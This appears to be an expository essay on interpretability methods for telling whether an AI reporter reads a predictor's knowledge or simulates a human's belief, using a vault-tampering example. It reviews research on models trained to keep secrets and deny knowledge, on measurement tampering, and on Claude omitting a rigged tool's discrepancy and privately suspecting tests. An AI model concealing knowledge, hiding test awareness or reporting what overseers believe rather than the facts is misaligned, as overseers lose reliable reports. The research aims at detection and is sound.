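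## What interpretability can show about which structure is used

Different experiments support different parts of the exact test for direct reporting. Probes and similarity analysis can show that a network's internal states correspond to something outside it, and interventions can show that the network's processing depends on those states. To find out which correspondence explains the network's success, an investigator has to strengthen or weaken rival correspondences separately and compare the effects.

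*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) summarises three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property. A probe must be able to recover the property from the pattern. Removing that information must make the network worse at its task. Copying the pattern into a run where the property is absent must make the network mistakenly treat the input as having it. These criteria rule out patterns that merely correlate with the property. But if a guard is usually right about where the diamond is, a predictor's variable for the guard's belief could meet all three criteria for representing the diamond's position, so the criteria don't settle which of two matching structures a state stands for.

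### Maps inside language models

Most of the evidence comes from language models, and the early experiments used models that are small by current standards. Researchers treat the activity of a layer with *n* units as a point in a space with *n* dimensions. In similarity analysis, they compare the distances between these points with the distances between the things the inputs mention.

In 2021, Abdou and colleagues gave colour terms such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" to the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. As Williams reports, they compared the resulting activity with CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system based on how people perceive colour. Terms for similar colours tended to produce similar activity. The match was modest but statistically significant with both methods they used.

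Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, looked for a similar match with geography in DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). For each of 100 countries, they ranked the other countries by real distance and by distance in the model's activity, then measured how well the rankings agreed on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The average was about 0.2 for each of three ways of measuring distance in the activity. If there are no ties, a score of 0.2 means that the rankings agree on 60% of pairs (for example, that Canada is nearer to the United States than Iran is). The agreement was statistically significant for only 5 of 20 countries, and Chen and colleagues did not consider this part of their evidence conclusive.

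In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave the names of nearly 40,000 places to Llama-2 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They then trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from weighted sums of a model's activity. For the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it had not been trained on. Similar probes explained 84% of the variation in when historical figures died, but only 36% for locations within New York City, where many of the places were obscure. More flexible, non-linear probes predicted the world coordinates hardly any better.

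A probe can produce a map that the model doesn't contain. Suppose a model stores only which country each place is in, with a separate direction in its activity for each country. During training, the probe could learn the coordinates of each country's centre and assign them to every city in that country. The result would look like a map of the world, but its geometry would come from the probe's training data.

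Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on all countries except one, then tested them on the missing country. For each city, the error was the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to the city's true location than the city's own predicted location was. Random guessing would give 50%. For the largest model, the error rose from 7% to 16% when the country was missing from training. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to others, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own arrangement of places and that the probe memorises how to convert it into human coordinates. They could not rule out that the model instead uses a hierarchy of yes-or-no features, such as membership of regions that cross national borders.

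For a structural theory, relative positions matter more than coordinates, so the test with missing countries is better evidence than the probe's overall accuracy. That test still shows only that a correspondence exists. Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons whose activity varied with place or time, and used basic interventions to check that the models relied on them.

### The rival structure in text

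Because these models learned from text, their internal maps might match patterns in writing instead of the world. Williams illustrates the worry with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people on separate islands communicate through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually replies in place of one of the people. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would not know what "coconut" means, because it has no way to connect the signals to coconuts.

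Structural theories seem to offer a reply, since the octopus could have internal states with the same structure as things on the islands without direct contact with them. But if the messages share that structure, internal states that match the messages would match the islands as a side effect.

Even much simpler systems can extract a lot of structure from word patterns. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) describes models that learn a vector, or list of numbers, for each word in a body of text. Subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the vector for "Italy" gives a result close to the vector for "Rome". A model trained on 783 million words also matched Japan with Tokyo and Florida with Tallahassee, although it matched "small" with "larger" when given the pair "big" and "bigger". A country-to-capital pattern in a modern language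 model is therefore not enough to show that the model represents countries and their capitals.

### Changing the states

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied how language models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters use this kind of pattern. When a model is given an example about France and Paris and then asked for the capital of Poland, it first builds up activity that would lead it to answer "Poland". A later layer then adds a vector that changes the answer to "Warsaw".

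The researchers then took the vector from the Polish case and added it in runs about other countries. It often changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". According to Williams, in many other cases it moved the right capital up the model's ranking of possible answers without changing the answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. The method failed less often on other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense.

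These results suggest that the processing treats countries systematically, since the same addition works for many of them. They do not yet show that the processing responds to a relation between vehicles, as Shea requires, because a network could add a stored vector to its state for any country without comparing two states. Williams speculates that the network might calculate the difference between its states for France and Paris and apply it to its state for Poland. The processing would then use a relation between states, but that relation might stand for a relation between countries and cities or for a pattern in how people write the names of those places.

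Chen and colleagues came closer to testing whether a match with the world matters. They trained a classifier to identify a city's country from the model's last layer, then altered the activity in an earlier layer so that a probe would place the city closer to its real location. The classifier became more accurate, and it became less accurate when they altered the activity in the opposite way. The model's own predictions of the next word, such as the country's name, also got better or worse.

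For the prompts about countries, Williams notes that worsening the match had a strong effect and improving it had a much weaker one. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the model was already close to its best performance. Some of the harm may also have come from disturbing the activity at all. Disturbance alone is less likely to explain improvement, so the small gains may be better evidence than the large losses. Changes of the same size in random directions would help separate these effects.

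Williams's main objection is that Chen and colleagues altered only the match with real geography. An improvement could also have come from a closer match with patterns in text, since text usually associates cities with the right countries. To show which match the model relied on, the researchers would have had to alter both and compare the results.

### Where and when a structure is used

More recent work has looked at other structures. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) identified a set of directions in language models' activity that corresponds to the positions of objects in three-dimensional space. Other researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports. A circle matches the week well because Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday.

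What an intervention can show depends on where it is made. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes interventions on a model's representation of the input from interventions on the activity that produces the output. Its tasks involve arithmetic with months, days and clock times, where several questions have the same answer. For example, July is both two months after May and four months after March. One method averages the activity at the last word over all questions that the model answers with one month, does the same for another month, and adds the difference between the two averages to the model's activity. If the model then switches answers, the investigator has found activity that controls the answer, but the model might not use the order of the months to reach it.

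The same problem could arise with a reporter. Adding a vector that makes it answer "yes" doesn't show that it read a variable for the diamond, since a human simulator also has activity that leads to "yes". The swaps in the exact test avoid this problem by changing the predictor's states and leaving the reporter's processing intact.

A network may also use a world model only in some situations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) calls this a local world model. In its example, researchers tuned a language model on descriptions of actions in a restricted setting. They found internal states that corresponded to the setting's state after each action, but had no evidence that these states explained anything about how the model handled other text. Similarly, a predictor might compute the diamond's position in ordinary runs but rely on something else when the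 footage is strange, and swaps in ordinary runs would not reveal this.

Even a state that a network uses in both situations may have different effects in each. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that pushing a model's activity in a particular direction made it more likely to answer "yes" in simple contexts when asked whether things were true, but could have the opposite effect in a conversation about chakras. The effects were more consistent in a conversation about consciousness. An investigator who finds the predictor's position states in ordinary runs therefore has to check that they have the same effects in tampered ones.

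### Comparing the world with what people write

Williams proposes an experiment that moves a language model's states towards the facts about capitals or towards patterns in text, and compares the effects. The experiment also works in reverse. The investigator would weaken the states' match with the facts and, separately, their match with the text patterns, and see which change did more harm.

The measure of success depends on the model's task. For a model that has only learned to predict text, the investigator would measure the probability it gives to what people write. Even by this measure, the match with the facts can matter more than the match with text. In Williams's example of a model imitating someone who is bad at geography, bringing the layer that represents the real capitals closer to the facts could improve the predictions more than bringing it closer to word patterns. If the model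 relied on word patterns throughout, no layer would show this result. For a model whose later training rewarded true answers, the investigator would instead measure whether its answers are true, and might reach a different conclusion about which match the model uses.

Investigators could adapt the experiment to compare facts with human beliefs. For example, many people assume that Reno is east of San Diego because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is to the west. An investigator could move a model's state for Reno towards the city's real position or towards the position people imagine. The effects would be most informative on a task that depends on where Reno is rather than where people think it is, such as predicting the sunset times in official tables.

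In the vault, the corresponding task is to forecast where the diamond will appear when the camera loop ends. Suppose an investigator has 100 ordinary runs and 100 tampered ones, and tries several changes of the same size to the predictor's position state. The results might look like this:

| Change to the position state | Correct forecasts in ordinary runs | Correct forecasts in tampered runs |
|---|---|---|
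| None | 90 | 70 |
| Towards the diamond's position | 98 | 90 |
| Towards where a human thinks it is | 98 | 30 |
| In a random direction | 80 | 60 |

In the ordinary runs, moving the state towards the diamond's position and moving it towards the human's belief are the same change, so they have the same effect. In the tampered runs, only the change towards the diamond's position improves the forecasts. The change towards the human's belief worsens them more than a random change does, which suggests that the predictor uses the altered state as information about the diamond.

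In the tampered runs, a person watching must be wrong about where the diamond is, and a later sensor reading must reveal where it was. Developers can arrange both by staging the tampering themselves.

The mistakes must also vary. If the loop always showed the diamond one place further from the door than it was, the human's beliefs would have the same order as the diamond's positions, so a set of states that matched one would also match the other, shifted by one place. To break the match, the investigator could use the same looped image while the diamond is in different places. Some runs should also include a guard who acts on the false belief. Otherwise the predictor might not need to represent anyone's beliefs, and the belief hypothesis would have little chance of succeeding.

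Developers can stage only the tampering methods they know about. The results will carry over to an attack that no human understands if the predictor represents the diamond's position the same way during that attack, but the experiment can't show that it does. Developers could stage many kinds of tampering, use some of them to find the position state, and test it on the rest.

### When any algorithm fits any network

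All these experiments require the investigator to find the variable before changing it. A network usually spreads a variable across many units, so researchers use an alignment map, a function that converts a layer's activity into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between runs and convert the result back into ordinary activity. In distributed alignment search, they keep the network's weights fixed and train the map so that the network's output after each swap matches the output of the algorithm they are testing.

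Denis Sutter and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function of each layer's activity, this kind of agreement is possible for any algorithm that performs the network's task. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
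3. For every layer and every possible output, there is activity that would make the network give that output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

The proof uses the fact that a countable list of inputs leaves almost all possible patterns of activity unused. The map can give every input its own value on each new coordinate, so any single coordinate identifies the whole input. When a swap produces a new combination of coordinates, the map can convert it into an unused pattern of activity that produces the output the algorithm predicts. In effect, the map contains a table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to be able to produce them.

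The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in ordinary runs, so both algorithms perform the reporter's task there. If the theorem's other assumptions hold, there is one map under which every swap between ordinary runs has the result expected of a translator, and another under which every swap has the result expected of a simulator. This is a new form of Newman's objection, because the relations among activities are chosen to suit the hypothesis. A tampered run would rule out at least one of the algorithms, since they give different answers there and the reporter can give only one, but swaps between ordinary runs would still be no evidence of which algorithm it uses.

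Sutter and colleagues also trained maps to see whether the problem arises in practice. In one task, a small network received two pairs of inputs and had to answer yes if the inputs matched within both pairs or within neither, and no otherwise. With linear maps, which in this experiment could only rotate or reflect the activity, the network's agreement with the most natural algorithm fell sharply in the third layer. With flexible, non-linear maps, agreement was nearly perfect in every layer. Flexible maps also produced more than 80% agreement for networks whose weights were still random.

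A second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model had to continue with "Juana". The algorithm being tested first works out the order of the names, then uses it to choose one. Only the two larger models learned the task, but flexible maps produced perfect agreement for untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. Throughout that model's training, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect agreement, while agreement with linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

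The flexible maps' accuracy dropped sharply when the investigators tested them on names that weren't used in training, which suggests that the maps had memorised something about the training names. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. One remedy is therefore to test maps on new material. In the vault example, an investigator could find the position states using some buildings and thieves, then test them on others.

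Another remedy is to allow only linear maps. This has some independent justification, because the layers of a typical network begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs. If a linear map can isolate a variable, the next layer may be able to isolate it too, which is close to Shea's requirement that the processing respond to the relation. But some networks store information in ways that linear maps miss. Sutter and colleagues also found cases where a linear map gave higher agreement than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may learn part of the answer.

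An investigator could also vary the map's complexity and measure how much agreement improves as the map becomes more complex. If a reporter fits the translator's algorithm under a simple map and the simulator's only under a very complicated one, it is more likely to be a translator. Researchers working on probes have proposed several ways to make such comparisons, including checking how easily a probe memorises arbitrary labels and measuring how concisely it describes the data, but none has become standard. Running the same search on an untrained network is a useful minimum check, since a map that works equally well there does not reveal anything the network learned in training.

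### States the network never reaches

In the proof, swaps that create new combinations give the network patterns of activity that it wouldn't otherwise produce. Ordinary interventions can do this too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such patterns divergent. They give the example of a network whose natural activity, for one class of inputs, lies within a circle of radius *r*. One input's activity might be at the circle's rightmost point and another's at its top. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives a point *r*√2 from the centre, outside the circle.

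Three common methods produced activity that diverged from natural activity: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activity with a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activity down into a few active features), and distributed alignment search. This divergence isn't a problem if the next layer's weights cancel out the unnatural part of the activity, because that part then can't affect anything later. But divergence can activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for natural inputs of the relevant kind.

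In one example, a small network gives a positive score to inputs of class A and zero to inputs of class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B inputs raises its score to 0.5, as an investigator would hope. But the whole score comes from a unit that no natural input in the example activates, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the network normally recognises class A. An intervention can also have effects that appear only when the context changes. In an extension of the example, the altered activity leads the network to choose class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, where it would not have chosen C without the intervention.

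This is a serious problem for the two reporters, because the most informative swap creates a combination that never occurs in ordinary runs. Let D and C again be the predictor's variables for whether the diamond is present and whether the camera shows one, and let L be 1 if the predictor represents the footage as looped. Suppose a reporter's answer is

C − max(0, C − D − L),

where 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no".

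| Run | D | C | L | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, diamond present | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary, diamond absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap of D from the second run into the first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Real tampering | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After the swap, the reporter answers "no", as a direct translator would. In the real tampered run it answers "yes", as a human simulator would. The swap created a state in which the diamond is gone, the camera still shows it, and nothing explains the difference. That state activated the second part of the formula, which is zero in all the other runs. A swap in the other direction, with the diamond present and the camera showing an empty pedestal, would expose this reporter, because it would answer "no". Other formulas could pass both swaps and still fail in real tampered cases.

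Grant and colleagues propose a way to keep altered activity closer to natural activity. For each swap, they find natural runs in which the variables already have the values the swap is meant to produce. They average the activity from those runs and train the alignment map with a penalty for producing activity far from that average. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence from natural activity without making the swaps less accurate.

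They also tested a version of the penalty that applies only to the variables being studied, using artificial data with ten classes. They measured divergence as how far the points in one cloud would have to move to match the other. With this penalty, divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while the accuracy of the swaps stayed above 99%. When they trained maps on one group of classes and tested them on another, the maps trained with this penalty did better. Differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

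Grant and colleagues acknowledge that less divergence doesn't guarantee that no hidden pathway is active, and they have no general method for telling harmful from harmless divergence. Their second version has been tested only in simple settings. To apply the method to the swap in the table, an investigator would also need natural runs in which the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, and those are tampered runs. Checking that swaps between ordinary runs are realistic therefore requires the examples of tampering that those swaps seemed to make unnecessary.

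With staged tampering, the investigator can change D, C and L together and compare the result with the predictor's activity in a real loop. They can then change only D in the tampered run, restoring the diamond while leaving the loop in place. This combination can also occur naturally, since a thief can loop the camera and fail to take the diamond.

### What a probe learns from human labels

A probe trained on human labels may find the wrong variable. Suppose an investigator trains a probe to find the predictor's variable for whether the diamond is present, using human answers about ordinary runs. If the predictor also has a variable for what a human observer believes, both variables fit the labels perfectly, so the probe may find either one or a mixture of the two.

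Its choice can depend on something as irrelevant as how strongly each variable affects the activity. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression, which penalises a probe for large weights. Suppose that changing the diamond variable D from 0 to 1 moves the predictor's activity by a distance *s*, and changing the belief variable B from 0 to 1 moves it by a distance *t* in a direction at right angles to the first. If D and B always agree in the training data and the penalty is small, the probe's output is approximately

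(*s*²D + *t*²B) / (*s*² + *t*²).

If the two distances are equal, the probe gives each variable half the weight. If the belief moves the activity three times as far, the probe gives 90% of the weight to the belief. In a tampered run where the diamond is gone and a human thinks it is there, the probe then outputs 0.9, close to a confident "yes". Yet it is correct on every ordinary run, including those held out of its training.

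Gurnee and Tegmark's test with missing countries suggests a remedy, which is to hold out a block of data for which the rival explanations predict different results. For countries, the block could be any region. For the diamond, it has to contain cases where the human is wrong, so holding out more ordinary runs won't help.

Using the probe to guide an intervention has the same problem. Pushing the predictor's activity in the direction the probe found may change both variables, so a direct translator and a human simulator may both change their answers. Erasing information has a similar weakness. One method, iterative null space projection, trains a probe, removes the direction it uses, and repeats until no probe can recover the property. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, report Harding's argument that this method can't distinguish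 the content an investigator has in mind from other content that varies with it. If the reporter failed after everything that predicts the labels was erased, the investigator wouldn't know whether the reporter had needed the diamond variable or the belief variable.

Probes for truth have run into related difficulties. Early probes used language models' activity to identify which statements were true, and some researchers described this as finding the models' beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein then showed that the probes did not generalise well, and asked for evidence that the models used what the probes found, not only that the probes were accurate. As Williams and colleagues recount, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded with new datasets and with interventions to check that the states the probes found affected the models' outputs. These steps make it more likely that a probe has found something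 the model uses, but they don't separate truth from what a careful person would believe unless the data include statements on which the two differ.

Developers can sometimes avoid human labels. In staged runs where a camera loop ends after an hour, they could train the probe to predict where the diamond was during the loop, using only the predictor's activity from that hour. The labels would come from the later footage, so a probe that read the human's belief would get many answers wrong. This works for facts that eventually leave a trace in a reliable sensor. For a perfect fake, developers would have to rely on knowing which stone they put on the pedestal.

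## Experiments on systems that report another model's states

An experimenter who knows the right answers can check a reporter in cases where other people would be wrong. Several teams have done something like this with language models by training one system to recover what another represents. Many of their experiments include cases where the facts differ from a model's output, but fewer include cases where the facts differ from what somebody believes. Cases of the second kind would distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

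### Models trained to answer wrongly

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a specific kind of mistake when "Bob" appeared. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 23 + 45 = 78. In questions about cities, he places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. They trained eight base models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 such tasks, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

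On Alice's questions, the answer the model is about to give is also the correct one, so a probe trained on them could learn to recover either. Bob's questions show which it learned. Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and probes trained and tested on Alice's correct answers scored 0.87. The best method trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, about 75% of the way from 0.53 to 0.87.

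The result depended on which layer of the network the probe was applied to. In the middle layers, most probes kept tracking the correct answer when the model gave Bob's answer. In later layers, some probes followed the model's output instead, although they were trained on the same questions. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on the training questions as it does in the best layer. Developers could follow this rule without any examples of Bob's mistakes, but the evidence for it comes from models that researchers trained to make mistakes.

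These experiments show that a network can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one, and that a probe can often find the correct one. But Bob did not supply the probe's labels. A competent person would also have labelled the hard questions correctly, so a probe that tracked that person's answers would have done as well as one that tracked the truth. The models also gained little from computing Bob's answer when the prompt mentioned only Alice. By contrast, a vault's predictor may have to represent a guard's belief in every run, including the ordinary runs used to train the reporter.

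To test whether the models used what the probes found, Mallen and colleagues compared two ways of finding a direction in a model's activity. One subtracts the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones, and the other uses logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a classifier. The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate, recovering 69% and 68% of the gap, but changing the activity along the first kind of direction affected the models' answers far more than changing it along the second. Two probes can therefore be equally accurate while differing in how closely they match what the network uses.

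Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without recovering the correct ones. They recorded how probes in every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then flagged any question that produced an unusual pattern. The best detectors scored 0.95 at distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's. However, every prompt that led to Bob's mistakes contained his name, a marker that would be missing if a thief tampered with a camera.

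### Recovering an opinion instead of the truth

A probe trained without labels can't copy a labeller's mistakes. This was part of the appeal of contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a direction in a model's activity that behaves like a probability of truth. For each question, the researcher appends "yes" to make one input and "no" to make another. If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two inputs, training minimises the sum over all questions of

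(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is smallest when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this measure doesn't favour truth over any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Let *h* be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Both terms are then zero for every question. The property could be whether the answer is "yes", or whether a guard would say "yes". The property a trained probe finds therefore depends on which properties are easiest to find in the model's activity.

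Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and looked for probes that separated positive reviews from negative ones. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

They then replaced the random words with an opinion. Each prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen view of the review. The probes now predicted Alice's view accurately and the review's actual sentiment poorly. The model had represented both, but the method found Alice's view, which was more prominent. When the researchers plotted the main directions of variation in the model's activity, the prompts formed groups according to Alice's view, with smaller groups inside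 them according to the review's sentiment.

Unlike the experiment with Bob, this one varies a fact and someone's belief about it independently within the same set of prompts. It tests the third condition, that an answer should not depend on a person's belief when the fact stays the same. The probes failed this test. The experiment doesn't show whether the model used either representation. Because Alice's view appeared in the prompt, the probes may have found traces of the words "positive" and "negative" instead of a representation of what Alice thought.

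Farquhar and colleagues reduced that worry in another version of the experiment. The prompt described Alice's general position but not her view of each example, so the model had to work out what she would say. On questions about companies, where her position mattered, almost half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search learned her opinion. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so chance partly determined whether a probe recovered the right answer or a simulated opinion.

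The size of the effect varies between models. With an instruction-tuned model, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the result was as clear. Mallen and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search rarely followed Bob's answers when they trained it on Alice's easy questions, and it recovered 54% of the gap. When they trained it on all the questions, including Bob's, it recovered 15%. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty, because a model's simulation of someone else's knowledge can have whatever consistent structure the method looks for.

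*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and colleagues, describes experiments closer to the vault example. They trained models on measurements of an outcome, then tested whether probes and further training could recover the outcome itself. The methods could learn only from examples in which the measurements were accurate. Someone who trusted the measurements would share their errors, so a method that succeeds on the remaining examples has separated the facts from what that person would believe. However, Mallen and colleagues point out that nobody had trained these models to predict the true outcome, which makes them less like an AI that knows more than its overseers. Roger and colleagues recommend next training a policy, a system that chooses actions, which would add the part of the vault example in which a search for good-looking footage produces the tampering.

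### Readers that answer in words

A probe answers one fixed question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activity as input and answer any question about it in ordinary language. The question comes with placeholder words, and the oracle receives the other model's activity at their positions. If **h** is the oracle's own activity at a placeholder and **v** is the activity to be read, the researchers replace **h** with

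**h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v** / ‖**v**‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The added part always has the same length as **h**, so activity from different layers arrives at the same strength.

Each oracle trained on about a million examples. Some asked about the instructions given to the other model, and others asked yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words that came just before or after the activity it was reading.

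The main tests used models that Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues had trained to use information while denying that they had it (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, 2025). One group hinted at a secret word without ever stating it. Another adapted its replies to the user's gender but denied knowing it when asked. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. In a third task, where the model followed encoded instructions that it would not reveal, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier internal method scored 52%.

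The oracle named the right word more often than guessing would allow. The prompts didn't contain the secret words, and the oracle had never seen activity from a model trained to keep secrets, so it must have got the information from the other model's activity. This supports part of the second condition, that a reporter's answers should depend on the states it reports. But the task only separates what a model uses from what it says, and nobody in it holds a false belief that the oracle might have reported instead. Cywiński and colleagues also found that they could extract all three kinds of secret most effectively by making the models continue a sentence that began to reveal the answer, which doesn't require looking inside them.

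Training an oracle on correctly labelled statements doesn't remove the original ambiguity, even if the oracle has access to another model's activity. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about evaluators who are right throughout training already covers cases where the agent observes more than its developers do.

### Whether the reader needs the activity

A more basic doubt is that such readers may use the other model's activity only to work out what text it came from. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Earlier researchers had evaluated readers on questions like "What is the currency of the United States?", giving them activity from a model that had processed the country's name. Li and colleagues instead gave an ordinary language model the name itself. Averaged over six kinds of question, it answered 64% correctly,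 the same as a trained reader built from the same model.

They also trained a separate network to reconstruct the original text from the activity, then asked an ordinary model to answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method did at least as well as the trained reader on four of the six kinds of question. A reader could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own general knowledge, as a fresh-inference reporter would.

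For a stricter test, Li and colleagues needed facts that the model being read had learned and the reader hadn't. They invented people with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained a model on biographies of them. In one version, the attributes fitted stereotypes associated with the names. In another, they shuffled the attributes between people, and in a third they made up both the names and the attributes. They then gave the trained model a prompt about one of these people and passed the resulting activity to the reader.

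When the attributes fitted the names, the reader gave the right country 72% of the time. It was right 3% of the time when the attributes were shuffled, and it was never right about any attribute when they were made up. The shuffled version is especially relevant to the two reporters because it separates what the model has learned about a person from what an observer would guess from the name. When the reader was given activity from the model trained on shuffled biographies, its answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts that model had learned, so it behaved like a simulator whose only evidence was the name.

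Li and colleagues then reversed the difference in knowledge by training the reader on facts about invented people and giving it activity from a model that had not been trained on them. A faithful reader would have had nothing to report, but this one gave correct attributes 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of these may have been lucky guesses. Even a lucky guess would have to come from what the reader had learned, since the other model had never seen the invented answers.

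Karvonen and colleagues' broader training improved on this. They repeated the shuffled test with their own set of invented people and oracles that had not been trained on those people. The oracles for openly available models gave the right attribute about 14% of the time, up from about 5% before training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles therefore recover some facts they could not have inferred from the name. A low score may also reflect how the model being read stores the information. When asked directly, the models trained on these people correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about them, but did little better than chance when the same questions called for a yes or no.

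Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training questions so that reconstructing the text would be less useful. They split a model's written reasoning into two parts, gave the oracle only activity from the first part, and asked it about the second. They chose questions that would be hard to answer from the first part's text. The correct answers come from the later text, which shows how the model's reasoning continued, so they don't depend on what an observer would have predicted. Labels taken from later footage in the vault have the same advantage.

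The full set of changes raised the oracle's score on their new tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The oracles still often invented details. In the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues could filter out many wrong answers by asking ten times and keeping an answer only if it came up at least eight times. The oracle was then right 94.3% of the time, but it gave a usable answer in only 19.4% of cases. Checking for agreement helps against unstable guesses, but it would not expose a human simulator, which would give the same wrong answer every time it saw the same misleading footage.

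Reading a model from a different family is harder still. When Li and colleagues trained a reader to interpret activity from another company's model, it scored zero on currencies, compared with 79% when the reader and the activity came from the same model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids reading across models by training an alternate persona inside the model, which can draw on the model's states directly. This is closer to the original proposal, in which the reporter shares the predictor's computation. But the persona can also draw on what the model represents about people's beliefs, so developers would still have to find out whether it reports those beliefs or what the model represents about the world.

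### Descriptions trained by reconstruction

All these readers, apart from the probes trained without labels, learn from questions with supplied answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed most of the need for those answers. One language model describes a piece of activity in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the first model when the second succeeds. After training, the rebuilt activity accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the original.

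One of their examples resembles a tampered sensor. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem using a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. The right answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. A separate method for tracing which internal features affected the answer supported this, since the early result had a stronger influence than the tool's output. Someone who saw only that output would have believed the answer was 492, so in this example the descriptions gave the model's own result even though the visible evidence was wrong. However, this is a single case, and both the model being read and the copy of it that wrote the descriptions could calculate the answer themselves.

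Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested more systematically whether descriptions could reveal that Claude suspected it was being tested. Descriptions mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never voiced the suspicion. These mentions generally became less frequent when the researchers made the scenarios more realistic. They became more frequent when the researchers shifted the model's activity in a direction associated with being tested, and less frequent when they shifted it the opposite way. Shifting the activity is close to the swap that the second condition requires, because the researchers changed a state and checked whether the report changed to match. But the added activity might affect the description without changing what the model believes.

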